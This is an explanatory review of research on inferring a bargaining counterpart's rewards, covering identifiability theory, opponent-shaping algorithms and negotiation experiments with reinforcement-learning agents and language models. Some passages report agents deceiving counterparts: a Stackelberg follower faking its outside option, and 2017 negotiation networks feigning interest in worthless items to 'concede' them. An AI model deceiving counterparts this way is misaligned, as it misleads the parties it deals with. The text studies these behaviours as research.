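An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants and on how it turns those wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the second part as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and returns the observed policy.

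Suppose Birch always buys from the cheapest supplier. It may want low costs and plan well. It would also do this if it wanted high costs but planned so badly that it always acted against its own goals, or if it wanted nothing and acted from habit. These explanations can be made to predict the same behaviour in every market, so watching Birch in other markets can't show which one is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer cannot choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the explanation in which Birch wants high costs is about as simple as the sensible one. The habit explanation may be simpler still, since it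 only has to describe the behaviour. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language. They conclude that the observer has to assume something about the planner that it cannot learn from observation.

The problem is probably less severe for trained agents than for people. Alder can reasonably assume that Birch's developers trained their agent to earn reward rather than avoid it. But training is imperfect, so Alder still has to make assumptions about the mistakes Birch's agent makes.

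### What a known decision procedure reveals

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines what remains unknown about an agent's rewards when the observer knows its decision procedure. The paper studies a single agent, but its results are relevant to what Alder could learn about Birch.

If Birch always takes its best option, its choices reveal little about how strongly it prefers that option. Suppose Alder sees Birch, choosing alone, pick the southern site over the northern one. Birch's gains from the northern and southern sites might be 1 and 2, or 1.9 and 2. Nash's solution is a coin toss in the first case and the northern site for certain in the second, so Alder doesn't know what to propose.

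Alder learns more if Birch sometimes makes mistakes. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to

e^(β × value),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If β is 1 and the north, the south and no plant are worth 1, 2 and 0 to Birch, it chooses them about 24%, 67% and 9% of the time. From these frequencies Alder can calculate that Birch gains twice as much in the south as in the north. Without knowing β, Alder cannot tell gains of 1 and 2 from gains of 10 and 20. That is enough for Nash's solution, which ignores the scale of each party's utility, but not for maximising the sum of the gains.

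Even when the observer knows β, Skalse and colleagues find that two ambiguities remain. One is potential shaping, which replaces the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with

R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and Φ assigns any number to each state. The agent in effect receives a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole course of events the extra terms add up to −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does, so its behaviour stays the same. This does no harm in bargaining from a fixed starting point, because it changes the value of every agreement and of the disagreement point by the same amount.

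The other ambiguity can do harm. Behaviour reveals an action's average reward across its possible consequences, but not the reward from each consequence. Suppose applications for a building permit succeed half the time, and Birch's behaviour shows that applying brings it an average reward of 1. The permit might bring 2 and a refusal 0, or the permit might bring 5 and a refusal −3. If Alder could secure the permit for Birch as part of a deal, Alder would need to know whether the permit brings Birch 2 or 5.

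Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when an action's consequences have different probabilities in the new environment, the old data may place no constraint on the average reward the observer infers for that action. This holds only when rewards depend on the next state, as in the permit example. The result matters for bargaining because agreements often change the consequences of each party's actions.

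### A responder with two reasons to refuse

Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) shows how unidentifiable preferences can make a negotiation fail. His example uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

People often refuse low offers, and a responder might do so for either of two reasons. It may dislike unfair treatment, or it may expect that a reputation for refusing will bring better offers later. Clifton calls the strength of the dislike F and the expected future gain I, and treats any share below 0.4 as unfair. A responder that accepts an unfair share s gets s − F, and one that refuses it gets I. It therefore accepts if

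s ≥ F + I.

(Here the responder accepts when it is indifferent.)

Only the sum of F and I affects the responder's decision. A responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 and one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15 both refuse every share below 0.2 and accept the rest. The proposer's probabilities for the two models therefore stay the same however many games it watches.

Now suppose the proposer and responder play a game that both know will not be repeated. There is no future gain, so the responder accepts any share of at least F. The true value of F is 0.15, but it is 0.05 in the wrong model. The table shows what the proposer expects to keep, depending on the probability it gives to the wrong model.

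| Share offered | Kept if accepted | Expected, wrong model at 0.9 | Expected, wrong model at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A proposer that gives the wrong model a probability of 0.9 offers 0.05, which the responder refuses, so both get nothing. A proposer that gives that model a probability of 0.5 offers 0.15, and the responder accepts.

Clifton acknowledges that he chose the prior to produce a bad outcome. At 0.9, the proposer prefers the low offer by only 0.005 and would switch to 0.15 if the probability fell below about 0.895. A slightly risk-averse proposer would offer 0.15 even at 0.9. The data also show that an offer of 0.2 is safe, provided the responder never expects to lose by building a reputation. The failure therefore requires the proposer to be confidently wrong, as well as the model to be unidentifiable.

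A different kind of observation could separate the models. If the proposer had seen the responder receive an offer of 0.1 in an earlier game without a future, acceptance would point to F = 0.05 and refusal to F = 0.15. But this works only if the responder believed the game had no future and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. If it refused out of habit, the proposer would again face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

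### Counterparts that know they are being watched

To use the reputation explanation, the proposer has to model a responder who is modelling how future proposers will react. Clifton points out that each additional level of beliefs about beliefs gives the observer more models to consider, so more of them may fit the same data. Adding agents makes this worse, since each one also has beliefs about all the others.

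A counterpart may also act to hide its preferences. A responder that doesn't mind unfair offers can refuse them to look like one that does. If both kinds of responder always refuse, an observer can't tell them apart from their refusals. The same incentive leads parties to misreport their preferences in words.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much a party can gain by misleading a counterpart that infers rewards from behaviour. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. One of the paper's examples is equivalent to a negotiation in which Alder offers Birch a share of 1 million, and Birch can accept it or take an outside option worth 0.2 million. If Alder's algorithm learns the value of the outside option from Birch's responses, Alder will offer 0.2 million and keep 0.8 million.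 But if Birch refuses everything below 0.9 million while the algorithm is learning, Alder will conclude that the outside option is worth 0.9 million and offer that.

The follower can compute its best pretence efficiently in any finite game of this kind. It cannot reduce the leader's payoff below what the leader could guarantee itself against the worst possible response, which is zero in this example. The computation requires the leader's payoffs, so Birch would find it harder to choose a good pretence if it didn't know Alder's rewards. The model counts only the final outcome and leaves out the profitable offers that Birch turns down along the way.

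A leader that expects such behaviour can plan for it. In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader commits in advance to a menu that specifies its strategy for each type the follower might appear to be. It can design this menu to account for the follower's incentive to imitate another type.

### What observers can recover from several agents

Observers of several agents usually assume that the agents are playing an equilibrium, but this still leaves many possible reward functions. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the example of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or hare separately. If both always hunt stag, an observer learns only that neither would gain by switching to hare alone. The observer can't tell whether both hunting hare would be a reasonable second choice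 or a disaster.

The observer can learn more if the hunters make occasional mistakes of a known kind. Their behaviour then reveals, up to a constant, the average reward from each action, given how often the partner takes each of its own actions, but it doesn't reveal the reward from each combination of actions. In a one-off game, adding to Birch's reward any amount that depends only on what Alder does would not change Birch's behaviour. This is a serious gap for bargaining, because how much Birch benefits from Alder's cooperation is often what Alder most needs to know.

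Rewards can be identified from behaviour in special cases. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) derives conditions for doing so in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but players in such games have nothing to bargain over. In other games, observers need more varied data.

Alder can create some of the variation itself. If it always offers Birch the same price and delivery date, it may learn from Birch's acceptance rate how much Birch values the package, but not how Birch weighs price against speed. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that a leader who only watches responses to one fixed strategy can end up with a poor strategy, even after infinitely many observations. The paper's algorithm instead chooses each new strategy to be as informative as possible about the follower's rewards. After an initial exploration phase, the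 leader's loss from imperfect knowledge shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of observations, so halving the loss takes about four times as many observations. In a simulated contest between rangers and poachers, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative tested.

The guarantee assumes that the follower responds according to its true rewards, with random mistakes of a known kind. It would not hold if Birch refused good offers to mislead Alder. The leader must also know which features of an outcome the follower cares about, though not how much it cares about each.

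Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much variation an observer needs when the game has changing states. Suppose there are M states and B possible combinations of actions by a firm's rivals, and the firm's payoffs can take any form. To identify them up to a constant, the observer must see the firm under at least two different transition rules, and against at least

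(M·B − 1) / (M − 1)

different rival policies, rounded up. With two states and two rival actions, this means three policies. With ten states and four rival actions, it means five. New transition rules cannot make up for missing rival policies.

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. A rival that enters a market with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 supplies three policies that are almost the same. Liu and Lin show that when the policies vary a tenth as much, an observer needs about 100 times as much data for the same precision, or 10,000 times as much if the payoffs depend on what two rivals do jointly.

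Data on American Airlines and Southwest from 241 US routes illustrate how hard it can be to infer a counterpart's rewards from its behaviour. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, which left little variation to learn from. Even the best-measured rival-dependent difference in payoffs had an interval 52.7 units wide, while observed behaviour had a range of 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

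An observer can also separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others by watching them with different partners. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) model an agent's reward as its own intrinsic reward plus a weight, positive or negative, times the average intrinsic reward of the others. They prove that an observer who sees each agent in two sufficiently different groups can recover the weights exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the agents play an equilibrium in which they make random mistakes.

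They tested this in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom work at a time. One chef earned reward for cooking, one for delivering and one for both. The table gives their main method's errors with 1,000 recorded episodes in each case, scaled so that random guessing scores 1.

| Pairs observed | Error in weight on others | Error in intrinsic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.076 | 0.225 |
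| All three | 0.008 | 0.016 |

The main method doesn't require the chefs to play an equilibrium, although the simulated chefs did. More importantly for bargaining, Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents know each other's intrinsic rewards, since otherwise their behaviour would change as they learned about one another. The result therefore shows what an outsider can learn by watching agents who already know each other's rewards, but not that two agents who start out ignorant could learn the same about each other. *DIML* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with relaxing this assumption by modelling how agents reason about each other's goals.

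### The need for a shared model

Several of these methods assume that the observer knows the environment instead of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues take the transition rules as given. Freihaut and Ramponi estimate them, but their bounds on how much data is needed assume that the observer can query a simulator for any state and combination of actions. Villin and Dimitrakakis test candidate rewards by computing what the agents would earn in a game whose rules the observer knows. Bergerault and colleagues avoid transition rules only because their games have no changing states.

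The observer also needs to know the counterpart's model of the environment, which may be wrong. Suppose Birch avoids the north because its simulator forecasts weak sales there, while Alder's simulator forecasts strong sales. If Alder assumes that Birch shares its forecast, Alder will infer that Birch dislikes the north for some other reason. It might then offer to pay Birch to accept the north, even though a guarantee against weak sales would cost less by Alder's own forecast.

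Even accurate inference doesn't produce common knowledge. If Alder works out Birch's rewards by watching, Birch may not know whether Alder has succeeded. This kind of doubt delays trade in Feinberg and Skrzypacz's model.

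## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

Researchers who train agents to cooperate have mostly given each agent the other's rewards, so that the agents don't have to infer them. Stastny and colleagues built their 2021 experiments on two algorithms from 2017 that use this information. One uses it to predict how the counterpart will learn, and the other to detect cheating and set the length of the punishment.

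### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

An ordinary learning agent treats its counterpart as a fixed part of the environment and repeatedly adjusts its policy to increase its own value. Two such agents usually learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent chooses in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate. Defecting raises an agent's own score by 1 point and lowers the other's by 2, so each gets −2 if both defect.

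Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed an algorithm, LOLA, for an agent whose counterpart is learning too. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define Alder's and Birch's policies, and V₁ and V₂ the values of those policies to each firm. The gradient ∇₁ lists how fast a quantity changes with each number in θ₁, and ∇₂ does the same for θ₂. Alder's update follows in three steps:

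1. Alder assumes that Birch will take one ordinary learning step, Δθ₂ = η·∇₂V₂, where η sets the size of the step.
2. Alder therefore maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). For small steps, this is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ·∇₂V₁.
3. Alder works out how this sum changes with θ₁, holding ∇₂V₁ in the last term fixed, and takes a step of size δ.

The result is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ·∇₁V₁ + δη·(∇₂V₁)ᵀ·∇₁∇₂V₂.

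Without the last term, this would be ordinary learning. In that term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much Alder would gain from changes in Birch's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how Alder's policy affects the direction in which Birch learns. Alder cannot calculate the term without Birch's rewards, because V₂ depends on them.

The prisoner's dilemma shows what could go wrong if Alder had the wrong rewards. Alder can teach Birch to cooperate by retaliating, because Birch gains 1 by defecting but loses 2 when Alder defects in return. If Alder's agent believed that Birch would lose only 0.5, it would calculate that Birch gains by defecting even if Alder always retaliates, and it would have little reason to learn retaliation. Birch's behaviour in a one-off game would not correct the mistake, since it doesn't reveal how much Birch benefits from Alder's cooperation. (This is a deduction from the formula; Foerster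 and colleagues gave their agents the true rewards.)

With the right rewards, LOLA worked well in this game. In 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other agent's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points a round, compared with −1.98 for the ordinary learners.

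The basic version of LOLA also requires the counterpart's policy parameters, θ₂, which a rival is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates them from the counterpart's past actions. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents that knew each other's parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, and agents that estimated them did so about 60% of the time. Since an agent that ignored colour would score about 50%, estimation preserved only about a third of the improvement. Both versions used the counterpart's true rewards, so the difference between them measures the effect of not knowing its policy.

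### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is easy to apply when each player has one action called "cooperate" and one called "defect". In a richer game, an agent has to work out which sequences of actions count as cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed an algorithm for this, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat or amTFT. If Alder uses it, it works as follows:

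1. Before deployment, Alder trains two pairs of policies in a simulator. In the cooperative pair, both agents maximise the sum of the two reward functions. In the defecting pair, each maximises its own.
2. During play, Alder's agent starts with the cooperative policy and compares each action Birch takes with the one Birch's cooperative policy would have taken. It calculates Birch's gain from the difference, d = Q₂(actual action) − Q₂(cooperative action). Here Q₂ is the total reward Birch can expect if it takes that action now and both agents cooperate afterwards.
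3. The agent adds these gains to a running total and continues to cooperate while the total is below a threshold.
4. Once the total passes the threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k turns. It chooses k so that Birch loses more than α times what it gained, where α is greater than 1, and then returns to cooperation.

Alder's agent needs to know Birch's rewards whenever it trains a policy, measures a gain or sets a punishment. Suppose it calculates that Birch gained 1 by taking a coin, and that each turn of punishment reduces Birch's reward by 0.2. With α at 1.5, the agent punishes Birch for eight turns, a total reduction of 1.6. But if the coin was worth 3 to Birch, Birch still has a net gain of 1.4 and an incentive to do it again. Overestimating Birch's gain could lead the agent to punish Birch when it had gained nothing.

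In Lerer and Peysakhovich's version of the Coin Game, two amTFT agents scored 63 points each, close to the 68 of two agents that always cooperated and far above the 2 of two defectors. Against a defector, an amTFT agent scored 16 points less than another defector would have, while an unconditional cooperator scored 58 less. An amTFT agent's partner scored 33 points more by cooperating than by defecting. In another experiment, new agents trained against a fixed amTFT agent also learned to cooperate.

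The Coin Game is symmetric between the players and has an obvious way to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that all cooperative policies divide the gains the same way, and left the question of how to divide them to other work.

### The 2021 experiments

Stastny and colleagues took up that question by comparing games with one obvious form of cooperation to games with several. They used four environments:

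| Environment | Can an agent gain by cheating? | Do agents prefer different agreements? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coin Game | Yes | No |
| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, Alder and Birch choose a site many times. Each time, if both choose the north, Alder gets 4 and Birch gets 1. If both choose the south, they get 2 each, and if they choose different sites, they get nothing.

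In the asymmetric Coin Game, a cooperation coin and a disagreement coin appear at the same time. The agents can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more than the other. Only the agent of the matching colour can collect the disagreement coin. The agents maximise the sum of their rewards by always going for the cooperation coin. If they maximise a welfare function that also penalises inequality, the disadvantaged agent occasionally takes a disagreement coin.

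Stastny and colleagues generalised amTFT to train its cooperative policy on any welfare function. They used the sum of the rewards and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty when the agents' recent rewards differ. LOLA does not take a welfare function as input. The researchers then tested agents with the partners they had trained with (self-play) and with partners from separate training runs (cross-play).

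In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents usually cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining problems, their scores fell slightly when separately trained partners followed the same welfare function, and sharply when they followed different ones.

LOLA agents had this problem in the repeated site game even though nobody had given them different principles. Some training runs settled on the north and others on the south, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate. An amTFT agent could not repair a mismatch either. If Alder's agent goes north and Birch's goes south, Birch gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got in the north. Alder's agent calculates that Birch gained nothing by deviating, so it detects no defection and keeps going north.

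### Agents that accept several welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues gave amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions to make agents more flexible. The agent starts with one function from its set. If its partner appears to be following another function in the set, the agent draws again from the set instead of punishing. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its functions. In the repeated site game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no function in common.

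The table gives the scores for pairs of amTFT agents in the asymmetric Coin Game. A pair scores 1 if it does as well as possible under either welfare function, and 0 if it does no better than when cooperation fails. The rows show what the agent in one position accepts, and the columns show what the agent in the other position accepts.

| | Sum only | Inequity-averse only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
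| Sum only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different principles score 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent holds which principle. This is probably because the cooperation coin favours one position. If the disadvantaged agent is inequity-averse, it takes disagreement coins, which its partner treats as theft and punishes. If the advantaged agent is inequity-averse instead, it would tolerate its partner taking those coins, but its partner never does. Stastny and colleagues observed amTFT agents punishing behaviour that was fair by another standard, but they do not explain the asymmetry in the table.

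Flexibility helps most in the worst case. If the row agent accepts either function instead of only the sum, the score rises from 0.12 to 0.91. If the column agent becomes flexible instead, the score rises to 0.69.

A flexible agent is also easy to exploit. Suppose Alder and Birch each decide whether their agent should accept either welfare function in the repeated site game, or only the one that favours them. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either site. Ignoring the rounds they lose before they agree, the average gains per round are as follows, with Alder's first:

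| | Birch accepts either | Birch accepts inequity-averse only |
|---|---|---|
| Alder accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Alder accepts sum only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each firm does best if it is stubborn and the other is flexible, but if both are stubborn they get nothing. The principals therefore face a new bargaining problem when they design their agents. (The figures follow from the payoffs of the site game and are not experimental results.)

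Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well an agent can do against partners with other principles without becoming exploitable. Suppose Alder's agent is trained for an equilibrium in the north and Birch's for one in the south. When they meet, Alder cannot average more than 2, because otherwise it would gain by leaving the southern equilibrium, which an equilibrium rules out. By the same argument, Birch cannot average more than 1. An agent that does better than this against a differently trained partner has given up the equilibrium property that protected it from exploitation.

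### What the 2021 experiments varied

All the agents in these experiments had the other agent's true rewards and trained in the same simulator. Partners differed in their welfare functions or, with LOLA, in their training runs. The score of 0.12 therefore measures the damage from a disagreement about fairness, not the damage that unknown rewards would do. To measure the effect of unknown rewards, an experimenter could train both agents on the same welfare function and give one of them wrong figures for the other's rewards.

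The experiments show that agents can fail even when they have all the information about rewards that the theory assumes, but the size of the failure is less certain because the researchers had to select among their training runs. In the site game, some amTFT agents trained to maximise the sum learned the more equal outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all the LOLA agents learned fairly equal outcomes. The researchers labelled those slightly closer to the highest total as maximising the sum, so the two groups of LOLA agents hardly differed.

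Flexible agents might also cope with some errors about rewards. In the earlier example where both firms maximise the sum, the south is worth 4 to Birch, but Alder's agent thinks it is worth 2. To Alder's agent, Birch's insistence on the south therefore looks like a preference for equality. If Alder's agent accepts that principle, it switches to the south, and the agents agree on the site with the higher total even though one of them has misunderstood the reason. But Birch could get the same concession if the south were really worth only 2 to it, so this flexibility could also be exploited. Stastny and colleagues did not test either case.

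### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

Other researchers have tried to reduce what an agent must know about its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed an agent that looks only at its own past rewards when it decides whether to cooperate. If its average reward is above a threshold, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. The threshold is

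T = (1 − α)·ρ_CC + α·ρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both cooperate, ρ_CD its average reward when it cooperates with a defector, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient it is.

One experiment tested the agent in a simulated fishery, where two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 and mature fish 3, and the fish mature as they swim across, so each agent helps the other by leaving the young ones alone. The tested agent cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from taking full advantage of it.

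The agent needs to know its partner's rewards during training, but not during play. It learns what cooperation looks like by maximising the sum of both rewards in a simulator, and calculates its threshold from simulated games. Alder could use this method without measuring how much Birch gained from each action, but would first need a model of Birch's rewards.

Judging by results is slow when results depend on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared their agent with amTFT in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2, and the two methods did about equally well. In a riskier version, the other player loses 20 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, so the average loss is the same. The table gives the results for the riskier game, which lasted 1,000 steps.

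| | Judges by own rewards | amTFT |
|---|---|---|
| Score against a copy of itself | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Loss from not defecting against a defector | 12.2 | 3.1 |
| Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | −5.7 | 2.5 |

The agent that watched only its own rewards cooperated better with a copy of itself, but a partner could profit by cheating it. An amTFT agent could detect cheating immediately because it calculated what the partner expected to gain from each action. In this game, knowing the partner's rewards was mainly useful for protecting against exploitation.

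### Learning by practising against the counterpart

An agent can also learn how its counterpart responds without modelling the counterpart's rewards. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which treats a whole sequence of games as one larger game. After each game, the opponent learns from what happened, and M-FOS chooses its policy for the next game. Over many such sequences, M-FOS learns by trial and error which policies steer the opponent's learning in its favour.

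M-FOS does not require the opponent's reward function or learning algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, it averaged −0.51 points a round against an ordinary learner, which averaged −2.14. These scores are better for M-FOS than mutual cooperation and worse for the learner than mutual defection. When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, it also exploited LOLA, averaging −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09. When they used a standard reinforcement-learning method instead, both sides averaged about −1.

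M-FOS trains by playing against the opponent repeatedly, so it doesn't need to be given the opponent's rewards. In the simple games, it trained on thousands of sequences in which the opponent started from scratch and made 100 learning updates. Its input in those games also included the opponent's current policy, but in the Coin Game it included only past play. Alder could train this way only if it had a copy of Birch's learning agent or a good imitation, and to build an imitation it would have to assume something about Birch's rewards. The method therefore reduces the information the algorithm needs more than the information the principal needs.

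Lu and colleagues also found that agents can fail badly even when they know each other's rewards. In their version of Chicken, an agent that drives straight gains 1 if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if they collide. Two LOLA agents with exact access to each other's value functions averaged −85.96, because each tried to teach the other to swerve and assumed it was an ordinary learner that would give way. Two M-FOS agents that had trained together averaged −0.01.

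*COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and cites earlier work hypothesising that it comes from LOLA's inconsistent assumption about its opponent. A LOLA agent assumes it can shape the other's learning without having to adapt in return, which is wrong when both use LOLA. Chicken is a bargaining problem because each agent prefers the outcome in which the other swerves. Having the correct reward function helped these agents little because they were wrong about how the counterpart would act on it.

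### Simpler models of the counterpart

More recent methods simplify the calculation but usually still use the opponent's rewards. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) assume that the opponent is Boltzmann-rational with β fixed at 1 and values each action by Q, the total reward it expects after taking that action. A LOQA agent influences the opponent's behaviour by changing what each of the opponent's actions will earn. For example, defecting after the opponent defects lowers the opponent's Q for defecting, so the opponent learns to defect less.

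A LOQA agent can estimate the opponent's Q instead of reading it from the opponent's network, but it uses the opponent's rewards to calculate the effect of its own actions. With β fixed, the scale of those rewards matters too. If Alder's figures for Birch's rewards were all twice their true size, Alder's agent would expect Birch to respond more strongly to incentives than it does.

In the Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged 0.3 points with each other and −0.05 against an agent that always defected. Unconditional cooperators averaged 0.35 with each other. The LOQA agents trained in two hours, while an improved form of LOLA from *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) took eight. The LOQA agents learned by playing against current and earlier versions of themselves, so their cooperation doesn't show that they would reach agreement with another developer's agents.

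Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a change in how an agent evaluates its own actions. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than what the agent would get on average from the same state. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, with two agents Alder replaces its own advantage at time t by

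A₁(t) + βγ·[γᵗ·A₁(0) + γᵗ⁻¹·A₁(1) + … + γ·A₁(t − 1)]·A₂(t),

where A₂ is Birch's advantage, γ the discount factor and β the weight on shaping Birch's behaviour.

The sum in brackets is positive if the interaction has gone well for Alder so far, and Alder then favours actions that benefit Birch. If it has gone badly, Alder favours actions that hurt Birch. Suppose the sum is 2 and βγ is 0.5. An action that lowers Alder's reward by 0.3 and raises Birch's by 1 scores −0.3 + 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 0.7, so Alder's agent learns to take it more often. If Alder mistakenly thinks that the action lowers Birch's reward by 1, the score is −1.3 and the agent learns to avoid it. An agent that is wrong about what Birch wants could therefore punish Birch while trying to reward it.

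Duque and colleagues report state-of-the-art cooperation and resistance to exploitation in several games of this kind. They also prove that existing opponent-shaping methods implicitly use the same principle. This suggests that such methods rely on information about what benefits the counterpart, whether they receive it directly or learn it by practising against the counterpart. The 2026 paper applies opponent shaping to investment policy and describes a version that handles more than two agents and incomplete observations. The formula for this version still contains every other agent's advantage.

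### Experiments with mismatched games or payoffs

Two of the experiments come closer to modelling principals with different information, though neither tests this directly. In the risky version of Pong, Peysakhovich and Lerer used cooperative and defecting policies that they had trained in the ordinary version. The policies were still suitable because expected rewards were the same in both versions.

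A simulator that gets the expected rewards wrong could do more harm. Suppose an agent in the fishery would really earn 2 per turn if both sides cooperated and 1 if it alone cooperated. With α at 0.1, its threshold should be 1.9. If its simulator overestimates the number of fish by a quarter, the expected rewards become 2.5 and 1.25, and the agent sets its threshold at about 2.4. Mutual cooperation brings in only 2, so the agent would treat an honest partner as a cheat. It would make this mistake even if it knew exactly how much its partner valued each fish.

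*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which two language-model agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. One agent, the shaper, learned to influence the other, an ordinary learner. The learner kept the original payoffs, but the shaper's were changed so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation. Without a shaper, agents settled on mutual defection and earned 1 each. With one, they cooperated in every run, and the shaper earned 5.88 and the learner 2.86.

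The agents cooperated even though the learner's version of the game had the shaper's rewards wrong. However, an ordinary learner responds to its own rewards and doesn't need to know its partner's, so the error had little chance to affect the result. The shaper, which steered the learner, had the learner's rewards right. The altered game also made mutual cooperation the shaper's highest-reward outcome, so the agents did not have to choose between rival ways of sharing the gains.

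## Experiments with language models that hold private preferences

The researchers who trained those agents nearly always gave them information about the counterpart's rewards. In negotiation experiments with language models, researchers more often withhold that information. Each model receives a written brief with its own valuations and learns about its counterpart only from what the counterpart says and offers. Agents built separately by two companies would be in a similar position.

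### A negotiator from 2017

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained neural networks to negotiate in English over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each party saw only its own point values for the items, which added up to 10 for the whole set. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

The researchers first trained a network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. They then improved it in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the network negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitation model and learned from the points it earned. With rollouts, it simulated how the conversation might continue after each of several possible messages and sent the most promising one. The scores in the table count a failed negotiation as zero.

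| Model | Agreement with the imitation model | Agreement with people | Model's score against people | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 87.9% | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Imitation with rollouts | 92.9% | 72.1% | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with rollouts | 94.4% | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

After reinforcement learning, the network was slightly more likely to reach agreement with the imitation model it had practised against, but less likely to reach agreement with people. Lewis and colleagues describe the imitation model as too willing to compromise, so the network probably learned to make demands that people would not accept. The network with both improvements averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model, but it failed to reach a deal so often that its overall score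 was no better.

The trained networks also learned to feign interest in items worth nothing to them so that they could "concede" those items later. This works only if the counterpart can't see how much each item is worth to the network.

### Frequent agreement, uneven deals

Recent models usually reach agreement even when preferences are hidden, but they often miss better deals. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, had models from two families negotiate five-issue job offers and supplier contracts. Each side had a private table of points. The sides wanted the same thing on one issue and opposite things on another, and they could gain by trading concessions on two others that each mattered more to one side than to the other.

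The models agreed in 96.2% of 160 negotiations. Only 0.7% of the deals were efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the joint value available. A random package that both sides would accept loses 24.1%, so the models achieved little by negotiating beyond finding an acceptable deal. In 76.6% of deals, they even missed the best outcome on the issue where they wanted the same thing.

Li and colleagues then asked the models what their partners wanted. The models named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Their estimates of the lowest total the partner would accept were off by an average of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale.

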